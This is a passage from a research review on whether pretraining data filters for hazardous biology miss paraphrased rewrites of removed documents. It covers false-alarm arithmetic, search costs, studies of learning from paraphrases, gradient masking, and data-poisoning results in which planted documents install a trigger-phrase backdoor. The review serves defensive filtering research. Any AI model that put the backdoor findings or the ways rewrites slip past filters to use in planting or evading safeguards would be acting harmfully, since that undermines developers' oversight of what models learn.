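The subjects differ too. Physics accounts for 66% of the test papers and quantitative biology for 2%. Like physics, biology has a rich technical vocabulary, so BM25 may well be as effective there, but the competition included too few biology papers to confirm it. Every test paper was also written as a scientific paper. A news item or a page for patients would have fewer rare words for the search to match. But a page that restates a single paper should be easier to trace than one that merges four.

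The largest gap is that the test did not measure false alarms on pages with no source. According to PAN's official task page, *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), a model wrote every test paper from at least two sources, so a system could return a list of papers every time and never had to decide whether a page had a source. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier plan to include authentic documents with no source in the collection, along with medical papers from PubMed, but the final test set had neither.

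A filter has to decide whether each crawled page restates a removed document, since nearly all pages restate none. Finding 96% of sources in the top 100 search results doesn't guarantee 96% recall at any useful threshold.

### False alarms in a large corpus

Suppose a corpus of 410 million documents, about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, contains 10,000 rewrites of removed documents, and a search catches 96% of them, or 9,600. The search's precision then depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of other pages it wrongly flags.

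| False-alarm rate | Harmless pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,100,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 410,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 41,000 | 19% |
| 0.001% | 4,100 | 70% |

The number of rewrites is invented, and with only 1,000 of them, precision at a false-alarm rate of 0.001% would fall to about 19%. None of the methods in the competitions has a measured false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages. The rates of 13 to 69% for pairs of scientific papers are not a good estimate, because those pairs were chosen to be similar, while most web pages, such as recipes and football reports, would rarely match a virology paper.

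Low precision may be acceptable if the total loss is small. The keyword blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of all documents, most of them probably harmless, and deleting another 0.1% would add little to that. But the false alarms could be concentrated in biology. If 1% of the corpus is about biology and all the false alarms occur there, deleting 0.1% of the corpus would remove 10% of the biology pages. A developer would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on biology pages separately.

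Plagiarism researchers and filter builders also differ on what counts as a false alarm. If two scientists independently publish the same result, accusing one of copying is a serious mistake. But if the result is hazardous, a filter should remove both papers, so a search that uses one to find the other is useful. Matching a hazardous paper to one on the same virus that contains no dangerous detail would still be an error.

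The choice of removed documents matters for the same reason. The blocklist's 8.42% is about 35 million documents, far more than the 100,000 in the competition. Most are probably harmless, so searching for rewrites of all of them would mostly find more harmless biology. A smaller set that experts or a strong model had confirmed as hazardous would work better.

### The cost of checking candidates

Searching for exact wording at this scale is already practical. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) indexed 50.7 million web pages with a tool that looks for chains of matching four-word runs in the same order. In a test with 2,000 texts, the tool could find 99% of partial copies with no false alarms. Such a search would catch a long excerpt from a removed paper, which MinHash tends to miss. But the tool is meant for near-verbatim copies, and its test counts paraphrases as non-matches,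 so it can't replace a search for rewrites.

BM25 is also feasible. Guo and colleagues report that sentence-by-sentence BM25 took one worker 2.3 seconds per test paper, once the index was built. At that speed, 410 million pages would take one worker about 30 years, or 1,000 workers 11 days. Web pages are usually shorter than papers, which would reduce the time, but a larger set of removed documents would increase it. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

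Checking with a language model takes much more computation. In the 2026 task, SCDG required a separate model pass for each of 1,000 candidates per test paper. Doing this for every page in the corpus would take 410 billion passes. If an 8-billion-parameter model processed 10,000 tokens in each pass, the total would be roughly 2,000 times the computation O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models.

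Running the model only on pages that a lightweight search has already flagged would keep the computation manageable. PAN's competitions have long rewarded efficient searching, and PAN's *Source Retrieval 2015* (2015) asked systems to find sources in a web crawl with little retrieval effort. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first search would flag about 420,000 pages. Comparing each with its single best match would take about 0.2% of the training computation, and comparing each with its ten best matches about 2%.

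How much this second step helps depends on its error rates. The pages it checks are mostly about the same subjects as the removed documents, so SCDG's 20% false-alarm rate on similar papers is a reasonable guess. At that rate, 82,000 harmless pages would remain flagged alongside 9,300 rewrites, and precision would rise from 2% to about 10%. The strong judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used on programming problems wrongly labeled at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. If it did as well on web pages and kept 96% of the rewrites, precision would be about 29%, and the developer would delete some 22,500 harmless pages to remove 9,200 rewrites.

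## Does a model learn from a rewrite what the original would have taught it?

A hazardous rewrite that gets past every filter matters only if it keeps the hazardous details and a model learns them. Research on medical text suggests that a single rewrite often loses many details and gets a few wrong. Research on how models learn suggests that they can learn the remaining details about as well from rewrites as from the original, and sometimes better. Neither line of research used hazardous text.

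### How much detail survives a rewrite?

The most careful measurements come from hospital notes, which are dense with technical detail but more abbreviated than research papers. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million notes. For a small sample, Gemini 2.5 split each note and its rewrite into single factual claims and compared the two sets. The table shows the results for two of the models. Long notes have more than 2,000 words, and "in pieces" means the model rewrote about 150 words at a time.

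| Rewriting model | Share of the rewrite's claims that the original supports | Share of the original's claims that the rewrite keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all sampled notes | 90% | 59% |
| Llama, long notes | 90% | 31% |
| Llama, long notes in pieces | 87% | 79% |
| Mistral, all sampled notes | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral, long notes | 96% | 72% |
| Mistral, long notes in pieces | 94% | 78% |

Omissions were much more common than errors, especially in long notes, and most research papers are longer than 2,000 words. Processing a document in pieces kept more of the claims but introduced more errors, because the model was given each piece without its context.

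The rewrites preserved general information better than specific details. Software that used them predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions about as well as software that used the original notes. It did worse at choosing among some 8,000 diagnosis codes, where its F1 score was 4 to 10% lower. Five kinds of concept were left out most often, including genes and cell components. A rewritten biology paper might therefore lose much of the detail that made the original dangerous, but keep its subject and still be flagged as hazardous by a filter.

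The most common errors came from misreading the clinical context, followed by confusion about timing, wrong measurements and invented claims. One kind of error was mistaking blood pressure values for breathing rates. A single wrong quantity can make a technical method useless, so even 97% accuracy doesn't guarantee that a rewrite teaches a method correctly. These models date from 2024, and larger, newer ones would probably do better, but corpus builders often use models of this size because they cost little to run.

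*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of medical web text, found similar problems in a corpus made for training. A language model compared 501 pages with their rewrites and flagged possible errors, and the researchers reviewed every pair flagged for invented facts. When the source was thin or garbled, the rewriting model sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline. A model is less likely to invent facts when rewriting a detailed paper, but papers contain many cautious statements that it could overstate.

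Rewriting models also add material. In an example from *RePro* (2025), other rewriting methods took a web page with five facts about the Gallipoli campaign and added loosely related history, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A rewrite can therefore teach something its source did not contain. Developers can train a rewriting model to stay closer to the source, as *RePro* does. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.94 between 1,000 documents and their rewrites by a model trained this way. But changing one number in a long document hardly affects the similarity score, so a high score is little evidence that any single detail was preserved.

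### Facts in one wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model can use a fact it has seen in only one wording. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and generated a six-sentence biography for each person. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

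| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only a single wording, the classifiers could predict the employer reliably only just before the text named it. The model had linked the employer to everything that came earlier, including the birth date and the university, instead of to the person's name, so it could rarely answer a question that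 gave only the name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only reliable clue. After the model had trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifiers could predict nearly all the attributes from the name alone.

A model trained on the web may still learn a usable fact from a single document, whether an original or a rewrite. The model in the main experiment had only 124 million parameters and was trained only on biographies, each repeated hundreds of times. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some people several biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had just one. Including questions and answers in the first stage of training raised accuracy to 86.6% with a single biography per person. Web text contains both question-and-answer pages and many facts in varied wordings.

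In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to real pretraining. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its original data while inserting passages about invented subjects. In one condition, they inserted the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps (parameter updates). In another, they inserted a different paraphrase each time.

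Each time the passage appeared, the model got better at completing sentences about it, and the gain then faded. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases did, even on reworded test sentences, but these gains generally faded faster. Chang and colleagues measured the rate of forgetting at three stages of pretraining with three kinds of test sentence, and forgetting was slower with paraphrases in seven of the nine comparisons, faster in one and equal in one. By step 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter model performed similarly in both conditions.

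By the end, paraphrases taught the model about as much as identical copies did, with no clear advantage. That is enough to make a faithful rewrite a problem for a hazard filter.

### Larger models and real documents

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, extended this work to models with up to 32 billion parameters and to real technical text. They used 36 computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports, all published after the main models' training data ended. GPT-4.1 paraphrased each document nine times. GPT-5-mini also restated it as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers.

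The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps in a setup close to its original pretraining. Every condition used the same number of tokens about the documents. Some multiple-choice questions tested facts stated in the original documents, and others required the model to combine facts.

| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
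| Original only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and new formats | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New formats only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to filtering, because it represents a corpus that no longer contains the original but still contains rewrites. The model trained on this text did better on both kinds of question than the model trained on the original. The difference in combined facts is less precise, because it is based on only 322 questions, but it is almost nine points and probably not noise.

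Training on the original taught exact wording better. When asked to complete a sentence with a phrase from the document, the model trained on the original gave the right phrase about seven times the probability that the model trained only on new formats did. But training on the new formats alone still raised that probability roughly 70-fold, so that model had learned much of the content without the original's phrasing. Both ratios are geometric means calculated from the published log probabilities.

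In this experiment, the model saw text about each document at each of the 100 steps, whereas in pretraining on a web crawl, a few rewrites of a paper might lie billions of tokens apart. In a similar experiment with the largest model, the original taught exact phrases faster at first, which could matter if a document appears only a few times. GPT-5-mini may also have added helpful explanations of its own. Lee and colleagues checked whether the new formats repeated the test answers more often, and found that the answer phrases were less common in them than in the originals.

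The advantage of new formats grew with the size of the model being trained. It was small at 1 billion parameters, clearer at 7 billion, and larger still at 13 and 32 billion. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with human-written restatements, but had these for only two documents. They didn't test models as large as today's leading ones.

The strength of the rewriting model mattered much less. Lee and colleagues tried 11 versions of the rewriting model, which differed in family, size and reasoning effort. The trained model scored between 38.5% and 40.5% on stated facts, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases, and a larger rewriting model gave no advantage. The best results came from gpt-oss-20B, which knew the least about the subjects when tested directly. A rewriting model can apparently restate a document well enough without understanding it as an expert would. Lee and colleagues caution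 that this may not hold for highly specialised fields, where a weak model could struggle to follow the text.

They also suggest that the two earlier studies got different results because their batch sizes (the amount of text processed in each training step) differed. Paraphrases helped more when batches were small. With 64 sequences per batch, the model trained on originals alone began to get worse after about 20 appearances, while the model trained with paraphrases kept improving until about 40. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, and Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048. The explanation is plausible, but those studies also used different models, data and tests. Since developers pretrain on large batches, close paraphrases probably teach a model about as much as repeated copies do, while changes of format may teach it more.

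Results from ordinary web text are consistent with this but harder to interpret. When Nguyen and colleagues added rewritten pages to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on a group of knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. Most of those rewrites came from pages that the comparison model was not trained on, and the much larger rewriting model could have added facts, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from a rewrite compared with its original.

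### Using and keeping a fact

Varied wording also affects whether a model can apply a fact or only repeat it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One training set repeated the fact in two fixed formats, while the other gave 24 varied examples, including questions about the fact and consequences of it.

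When asked, for example, whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, models trained on repeated statements often stated the melting rule but failed to conclude that the container would melt. Counting such answers as correct raised their scores by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Most of this difference remained when the varied examples only restated the fact without giving its consequences.

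O'Neill and colleagues then taught the smaller model 20 facts in sequence. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples. In a further experiment, varying the wording of later facts raised retention of an earlier one by 37.6 points, while varying the wording of the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Learning a fact from several rewrites therefore does not seem to make it last longer, and the later text in pretraining is varied anyway.

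A wrong answer also doesn't mean that a model has completely forgotten a fact. When models trained on repeated statements of a fact failed every question about it, the statement typically kept 69% of the rise in log probability that training had produced. A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge could likewise retain traces of what it learned.

### Why several rewrites may teach more than one copy

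Duplicate removal discards identical copies but misses most rewrites, so the realistic comparison is between many rewrites and a single copy. Chang et al. and Lee et al. instead compared rewrites with many copies.

Extra appearances of a fact help because models forget. Chang and colleagues found that a model lost roughly the same share of its gain each time the number of training steps since the last appearance doubled. The next appearance adds to whatever gain remains, but if the gap is too long, the earlier gain has disappeared and the model never accumulates enough to state the fact. Each additional rewrite containing the fact shortens the average gap, which helps whether or not varied wording has any benefit of its own.

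Several rewrites of a document can also together include details that any one of them leaves out. Suppose a piece of knowledge depends on ten details and each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping each one, which is close to Mistral's average on hospital notes. The chance that one rewrite contains all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With two rewrites, each detail has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and the chance that all ten appear across the two rises to 66%. With three rewrites, it is 92%.

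Those figures assume that each rewrite drops details at random. Real models probably tend to drop the same details, such as numbers in a long methods section, so extra rewrites would help less. The model being trained also has to combine details from separate documents, which is harder than learning them from one. On the other hand, if one rewrite gets a number wrong and the others get it right, the correct number will appear more often in the training data.

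Additional rewrites probably teach a model less if they all resemble each other. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that the gains from plain paraphrases and generated questions levelled off as researchers produced more text. When a model chose a wider variety of ways to study the source, recall kept improving up to 4 billion words. A news item, lecture notes and a forum answer based on one paper may therefore teach more than three close paraphrases, provided each version keeps the relevant details.

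### Models trained on rewritten harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewrites of harmful web pages. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The rewrites were meant to preserve the information while explaining its risks. The most harmful pages became either ethics lessons or dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

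The team wanted the rewrites to keep historical and scientific facts, but one of their examples suggests that rewriting can remove specific details. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the published part of the rewrite, a parent explains to a child what lynchings were, without mentioning Duluth or the year.

Maini and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues later did the same for two of them. Compliance depends on willingness as well as knowledge. Neither team appears to report the models' scores on WMDP, a proxy test for hazardous knowledge, so how much of this proxy knowledge the models had is unknown.

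After further training on mathematics problems, Maini and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The rate was 43.8% for a model trained only on the safest pages and 33.6% when the team added the rewrites. Adding the refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding the ethics lessons as well reduced it to 20.0%. The drop from 43.8% to 33.6% could come from the rewriting or from subjects in the rewrites that the safest pages lacked. To separate the two, the team would have needed a model trained on the same pages in their original wording, without the most harmful ones.

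O'Brien and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters, a baseline and one that they describe as trained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make harmful through fine-tuning, and much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of compliance. This comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than against general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. If so, the results of *Safety Pretraining* are weak evidence about whether a model would learn technical facts from a rewrite.

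Another experiment in *Deep Ignorance* used deliberately false rewrites of the proxy papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced one set with errors that a non-expert would not notice, and another that changed the text radically and repeatedly referred to school-level cell biology. O'Brien and colleagues added these rewrites to the final phase of training, expecting them to reduce hazard-proxy knowledge further than filtering alone, but the models' scores often rose.

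The team suspects that training on text that reads like biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. Such clues are common in the biology part of WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some true statements may also have survived in the false rewrites. A higher WMDP score after training on faithful rewrites would therefore not prove that a model had learned the papers' facts. To show that, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained on rewrites that keep the same style and vocabulary but leave out those facts.

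## How much do missed rewrites weaken the filtering?

Every filter misses some hazardous originals, and missed rewrites add to them. The damage depends on how many documents get through in total and how much a model learns from that many. The total is simple to calculate, but nobody has measured two of the numbers needed.

### Counting the survivors

Suppose a crawl contains N hazardous originals and the filter has recall r on them. Each original has R rewrites on average, and the filter has recall s on the rewrites. The number of hazardous documents left in the corpus is

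N(1 − r) + NR(1 − s).

If N is 100,000 and r is 0.98, then 2,000 originals survive. The table shows what rewrites add.

| Rewrites per original (R) | Recall on rewrites (s) | Surviving rewrites | All survivors | Survivors as a share of all hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 6.0% |
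| 1 | 0.8 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 11.0% |

R and s have not been measured, so these figures are only illustrations. Even r is uncertain, because 0.98 comes from the blocklist test in *Deep Ignorance*, which left recall on web pages unknown.

More rewrites than originals survive filtering once R exceeds (1 − r)/(1 − s). That threshold is one rewrite for every five originals when s is 0.9, and one for every ten when s is 0.8. In the last row, 22,000 documents survive. Catching every original would remove only 2,000 of them, while raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove 10,000.

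The surviving documents can come from a much smaller number of originals. If each original in the last row has exactly one rewrite, and the filter misses documents independently, about 21,600 originals survive in at least one version. If the same 100,000 rewrites all restate 1,000 well-known papers, 22,000 documents still survive, but they come from only about 2,980 originals. Most rewrites are presumably of popular papers, so a model would train on many versions of a few documents, while most of the others would be missing from its training data.

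### A filter that misses some of the Spanish

Shilov and colleagues measured what a model learns when a filter misses a known share of the text it is meant to remove. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish standing in for hazardous knowledge. A Claude model had made the translations for the experiment, so the team knew the language of every story and could choose how much Spanish the filter would miss.

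The filter was judged by the model's loss on Spanish text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text. A successful filter keeps this loss high, but in this experiment it fell quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. When the filter missed 1% of the Spanish stories (about 21,000, judging by the published training settings), the model already predicted Spanish better than one trained with a perfect filter.

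### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

As an alternative, Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, which keeps the target text in the training data but limits which parameters can learn from it. The developer reserves part of the model for the target subject, in this case about 3% of the units in each layer. When a training document has a target label, only the reserved parameters change. For some documents confidently labelled harmless, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other documents, including any target text that the labels missed, train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

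Missed target text could change any parameter, but in the Spanish experiment it mostly changed the reserved ones. The team thinks this happened because, once those parameters specialise in the target subject, further text on it tends to use and update them even without a label.

To measure how much knowledge escaped, the team worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the masked model. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the masked model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. A filter could have missed no more than about 0.13% of the Spanish to do equally well. The proportion that escaped fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

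An unlabeled hazardous rewrite would be an example of this missed target text, so the method could limit what a model retains from it. That depends on whether the model uses the same parameters to process a popular article as it does to process the research paper behind it, and the study did not test this.

Masking also has a drawback. In a second experiment, the team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. For each model, the table shows how much training computation an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well, as a percentage of the ordinary model's full training run.

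| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filter that also removes the neighbouring subjects | 4% | 33% | 115% |

Models trained on filtered data score above 100% on general subjects because the freed training time went to those subjects. Models trained with masking lose about 5% on those subjects, and the developer has to train on the hazardous documents instead of deleting them.

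Both filters removed most of the biology in this experiment, even though an automatic classifier had sorted the articles and presumably made mistakes. Filtering lost less of its effect here than it did for Spanish. But the same classifier chose the biology articles in the test, so the scores may not reflect knowledge from articles it tends to mislabel.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that models with removable modules closely matched filtered models across a range of sizes. A modular model needs only one training run, while filtering requires a separate run for each combination of removed subjects.

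In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with pretrained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. They add new experts, train only those on hazardous text, and then delete them. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general-knowledge test by less than three. After 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, WMDP accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best competing method.

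This approach could help with missed rewrites because it starts with everything the model has learned, whatever the source. But the developer still needs labelled hazardous text, and we can't tell from this how well the method removes facts that the labelled text doesn't contain.

### Four filters with similar scores

The results in *Deep Ignorance* seem at first to conflict with those of the Spanish experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, using four combinations of their blocklist and classifier. The table gives accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biology test. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion version, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability.

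| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice | Completion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

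Random guessing scores 25%, so the filters eliminated between 59% and 67% of the average score above chance. On the completion test, scores were barely above chance. Each test has about 900 to 1,100 questions, so the 1.1-point spread among the four averages could easily be noise. Yet in the final phase, the blocklist alone removed nearly twice as many documents as the blocklist with the classifier.

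The comparison doesn't show that missed documents do little harm, because all four filters begin with the same blocklist and let through whatever it misses. The filters differ only in how they treat flagged documents, most of which are harmless. Shilov and colleagues did vary the share of documents missed. The *Deep Ignorance* team also trained a model with a much weaker filter, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase, but the published comparison has no score for it.

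The two studies also differ in what they measure and what they filter out. Loss can show a slight improvement in predicting Spanish, but a model can learn scattered facts about virology without answering noticeably more test questions correctly. Spanish stories all use the same grammar and much of the same simple vocabulary, so a few that the filter misses teach a model much of what the rest would have taught. A technical fact may appear in only a handful of documents, and a missed paper on one virus teaches a model little about another.

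A rough estimate suggests that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models trained on many proxy documents. The blocklist flagged about 35 million documents in the main phase. If 11% of them were proxy material, as in the sample that Llama labelled, the blocklist removed nearly four million proxy documents. At 98% recall, it would have missed about 80,000 others, or more if its recall on web pages was lower. Even so, the model trained on data filtered by the blocklist alone scored at chance on the completion test.

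The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the proxy papers themselves, using a total of 305 million tokens over two passes. The models showed substantial resistance. Those 305 million tokens are more hazardous-proxy text than 22,000 surviving documents of similar length would contain, but Shilov and colleagues point to evidence that a model may learn less from text in fine-tuning than from the same text in pretraining.

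Missed rewrites may do more harm than the same number of missed originals. The originals that a blocklist misses contain few of the listed terms, so they probably carry less technical detail than the ones it catches. A rewrite, however, can restate one of the most detailed papers in the removed set. This makes missed rewrites partly like the missed Spanish stories, which were a random sample of the whole target, although the missed rewrites may have lost some of the hazardous detail.

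### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Researchers disagree about whether 2,000 documents that survive filtering are less dangerous in a large corpus, where they make up a smaller share of the data, than in a small one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that was poisoned hardly mattered to whether an attack worked. They planted documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, then trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, with totals ranging from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016%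 for the largest.

Shilov and colleagues got similar results when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples. They take the finding to mean that larger models will need more accurate filters.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that how well a model memorises a text depends partly on the text's share of the training data. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted the same texts into both corpora. The texts included biographies, book passages and test questions, and each appeared between one and 256 times. When texts appeared the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorised less than the one trained on the smaller corpus on nearly every task.

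Model size explains part of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues also found that the larger model needed fewer appearances to memorise a text. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, the models grow along with the corpus, so their greater ability to learn from a few examples could cancel out the dilution. But model size can't explain all of the disagreement, because Souly and colleagues also trained models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

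The rest probably comes from what the models had to learn. All 250 planted documents pair the same phrase with the same response, and the phrase has no other use in the training data that could weaken the association. With biographies, millions of similar facts about other people interfere with learning the details. Surviving hazardous documents are more like the biographies, since 250 papers on different subjects would cover each subject only once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more examples.

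*Hubble* is therefore the better guide to knowledge. When biographies appeared many times and the question gave only a name, its 8-billion-parameter model recalled personal details better after training on paraphrases than on exact copies. Its 1-billion-parameter models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and remembered texts from the last quarter better than texts spread throughout, so a few missed rewrites in the final phase may weaken the filtering more than the same number earlier.

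Dilution is less reassuring for rewrites than for a fixed set of planted texts. Wei and colleagues enlarged the corpus without adding more of the sensitive text, whereas a developer who doubles a web crawl will probably collect about twice as many hazardous rewrites, so their share stays roughly the same. As the corpus grows, the risk therefore stays level if it depends on the share of rewrites and rises if it depends on their number.

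### Filtering errors in larger models

Rathi and Radford provide the most direct recent evidence on labelling errors, using medical text as the target for filtering. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They added errors by randomly flipping some of its decisions, then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but each further increase did less additional damage. The Spanish result was similar, but medical text is closer to hazardous biology. The random flips also removed harmless text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missed text.

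With the ordinary error rate, filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. With token filtering, the fraction was less than 1/7,000. So up to this size, larger models did not need a more accurate filter to keep the same benefit. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

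*DETER* offers a way to counteract what a model learns from missed documents. After every 50th training step on the filtered corpus, an extra step makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The extra steps also weakened medical knowledge beyond the documents they used, so they might offset some of what a model learns from missed rewrites. The team did not vary how many documents the filter missed.

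When filtering was used alone, fine-tuning on surprisingly little text was enough to undo its effect on this measure. It took a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of 15 to 20 research papers. Part of the recovery probably comes from the model getting used to the style of medical papers, which improves prediction without adding much knowledge. Fine-tuning also presents the papers together at the end of training, whereas missed rewrites would be scattered through a corpus.

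A model may still learn an ability after a filter has removed every document it can recognise. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained only on pictures that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images, and that this held for several filters. An image model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, but a specific technical fact usually has to appear in the training data for a model to learn it. Skills that draw on many ordinary facts fall in between. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous text, how much data that would take, and how the answer changes with scale.

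## What can the builders of a training corpus do about rewrites?

Corpus builders can test how many rewrites of hazardous documents their own filter misses, though they can't stop strangers from posting such rewrites. Testing the filter is much less of a burden than searching a whole crawl or discarding more biology text, and builders should use the result to decide whether those larger measures are worthwhile.

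### Testing a filter on unfamiliar rewrites

The developer would measure the filter's recall on expert-labelled documents not used to build it, and compare this with its recall on rewrites of the same documents in several formats. Several models should write the rewrites, including at least one whose output was not used to build the filter, in case the classifier has learned one model's style.

With 400 rewrites and a recall of about 90%, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The computing cost is negligible compared with the cost of training a model, so the main expense is expert time.

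*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a small version of this comparison for offensive posts, meant to test whether model-written text could stand in for real harmful text. Language models rewrote 200 posts from the forum 4chan that a moderation classifier had flagged. The classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites, or 92%. The other 16 may have become harmless, or the classifier may have missed them.

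*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that screen chatbot output, had one model write the harmful responses and another paraphrase them to suppress clues to the first model's style. The second model has a style too, so testing with several models is safer.

### Searching new crawls

Searching the corpus for matches to the removed documents can't find rewrites of documents that nobody removed. Even a low false-alarm rate leaves many wrong matches for a stronger model to check.

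A developer should search only for rewrites of confirmed hazardous documents, because a harm classifier can label benign documents as severe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited the classifier that Maini and colleagues built to score web pages for harm. Of 975 documents in the classifier's most severe category, the audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes included domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

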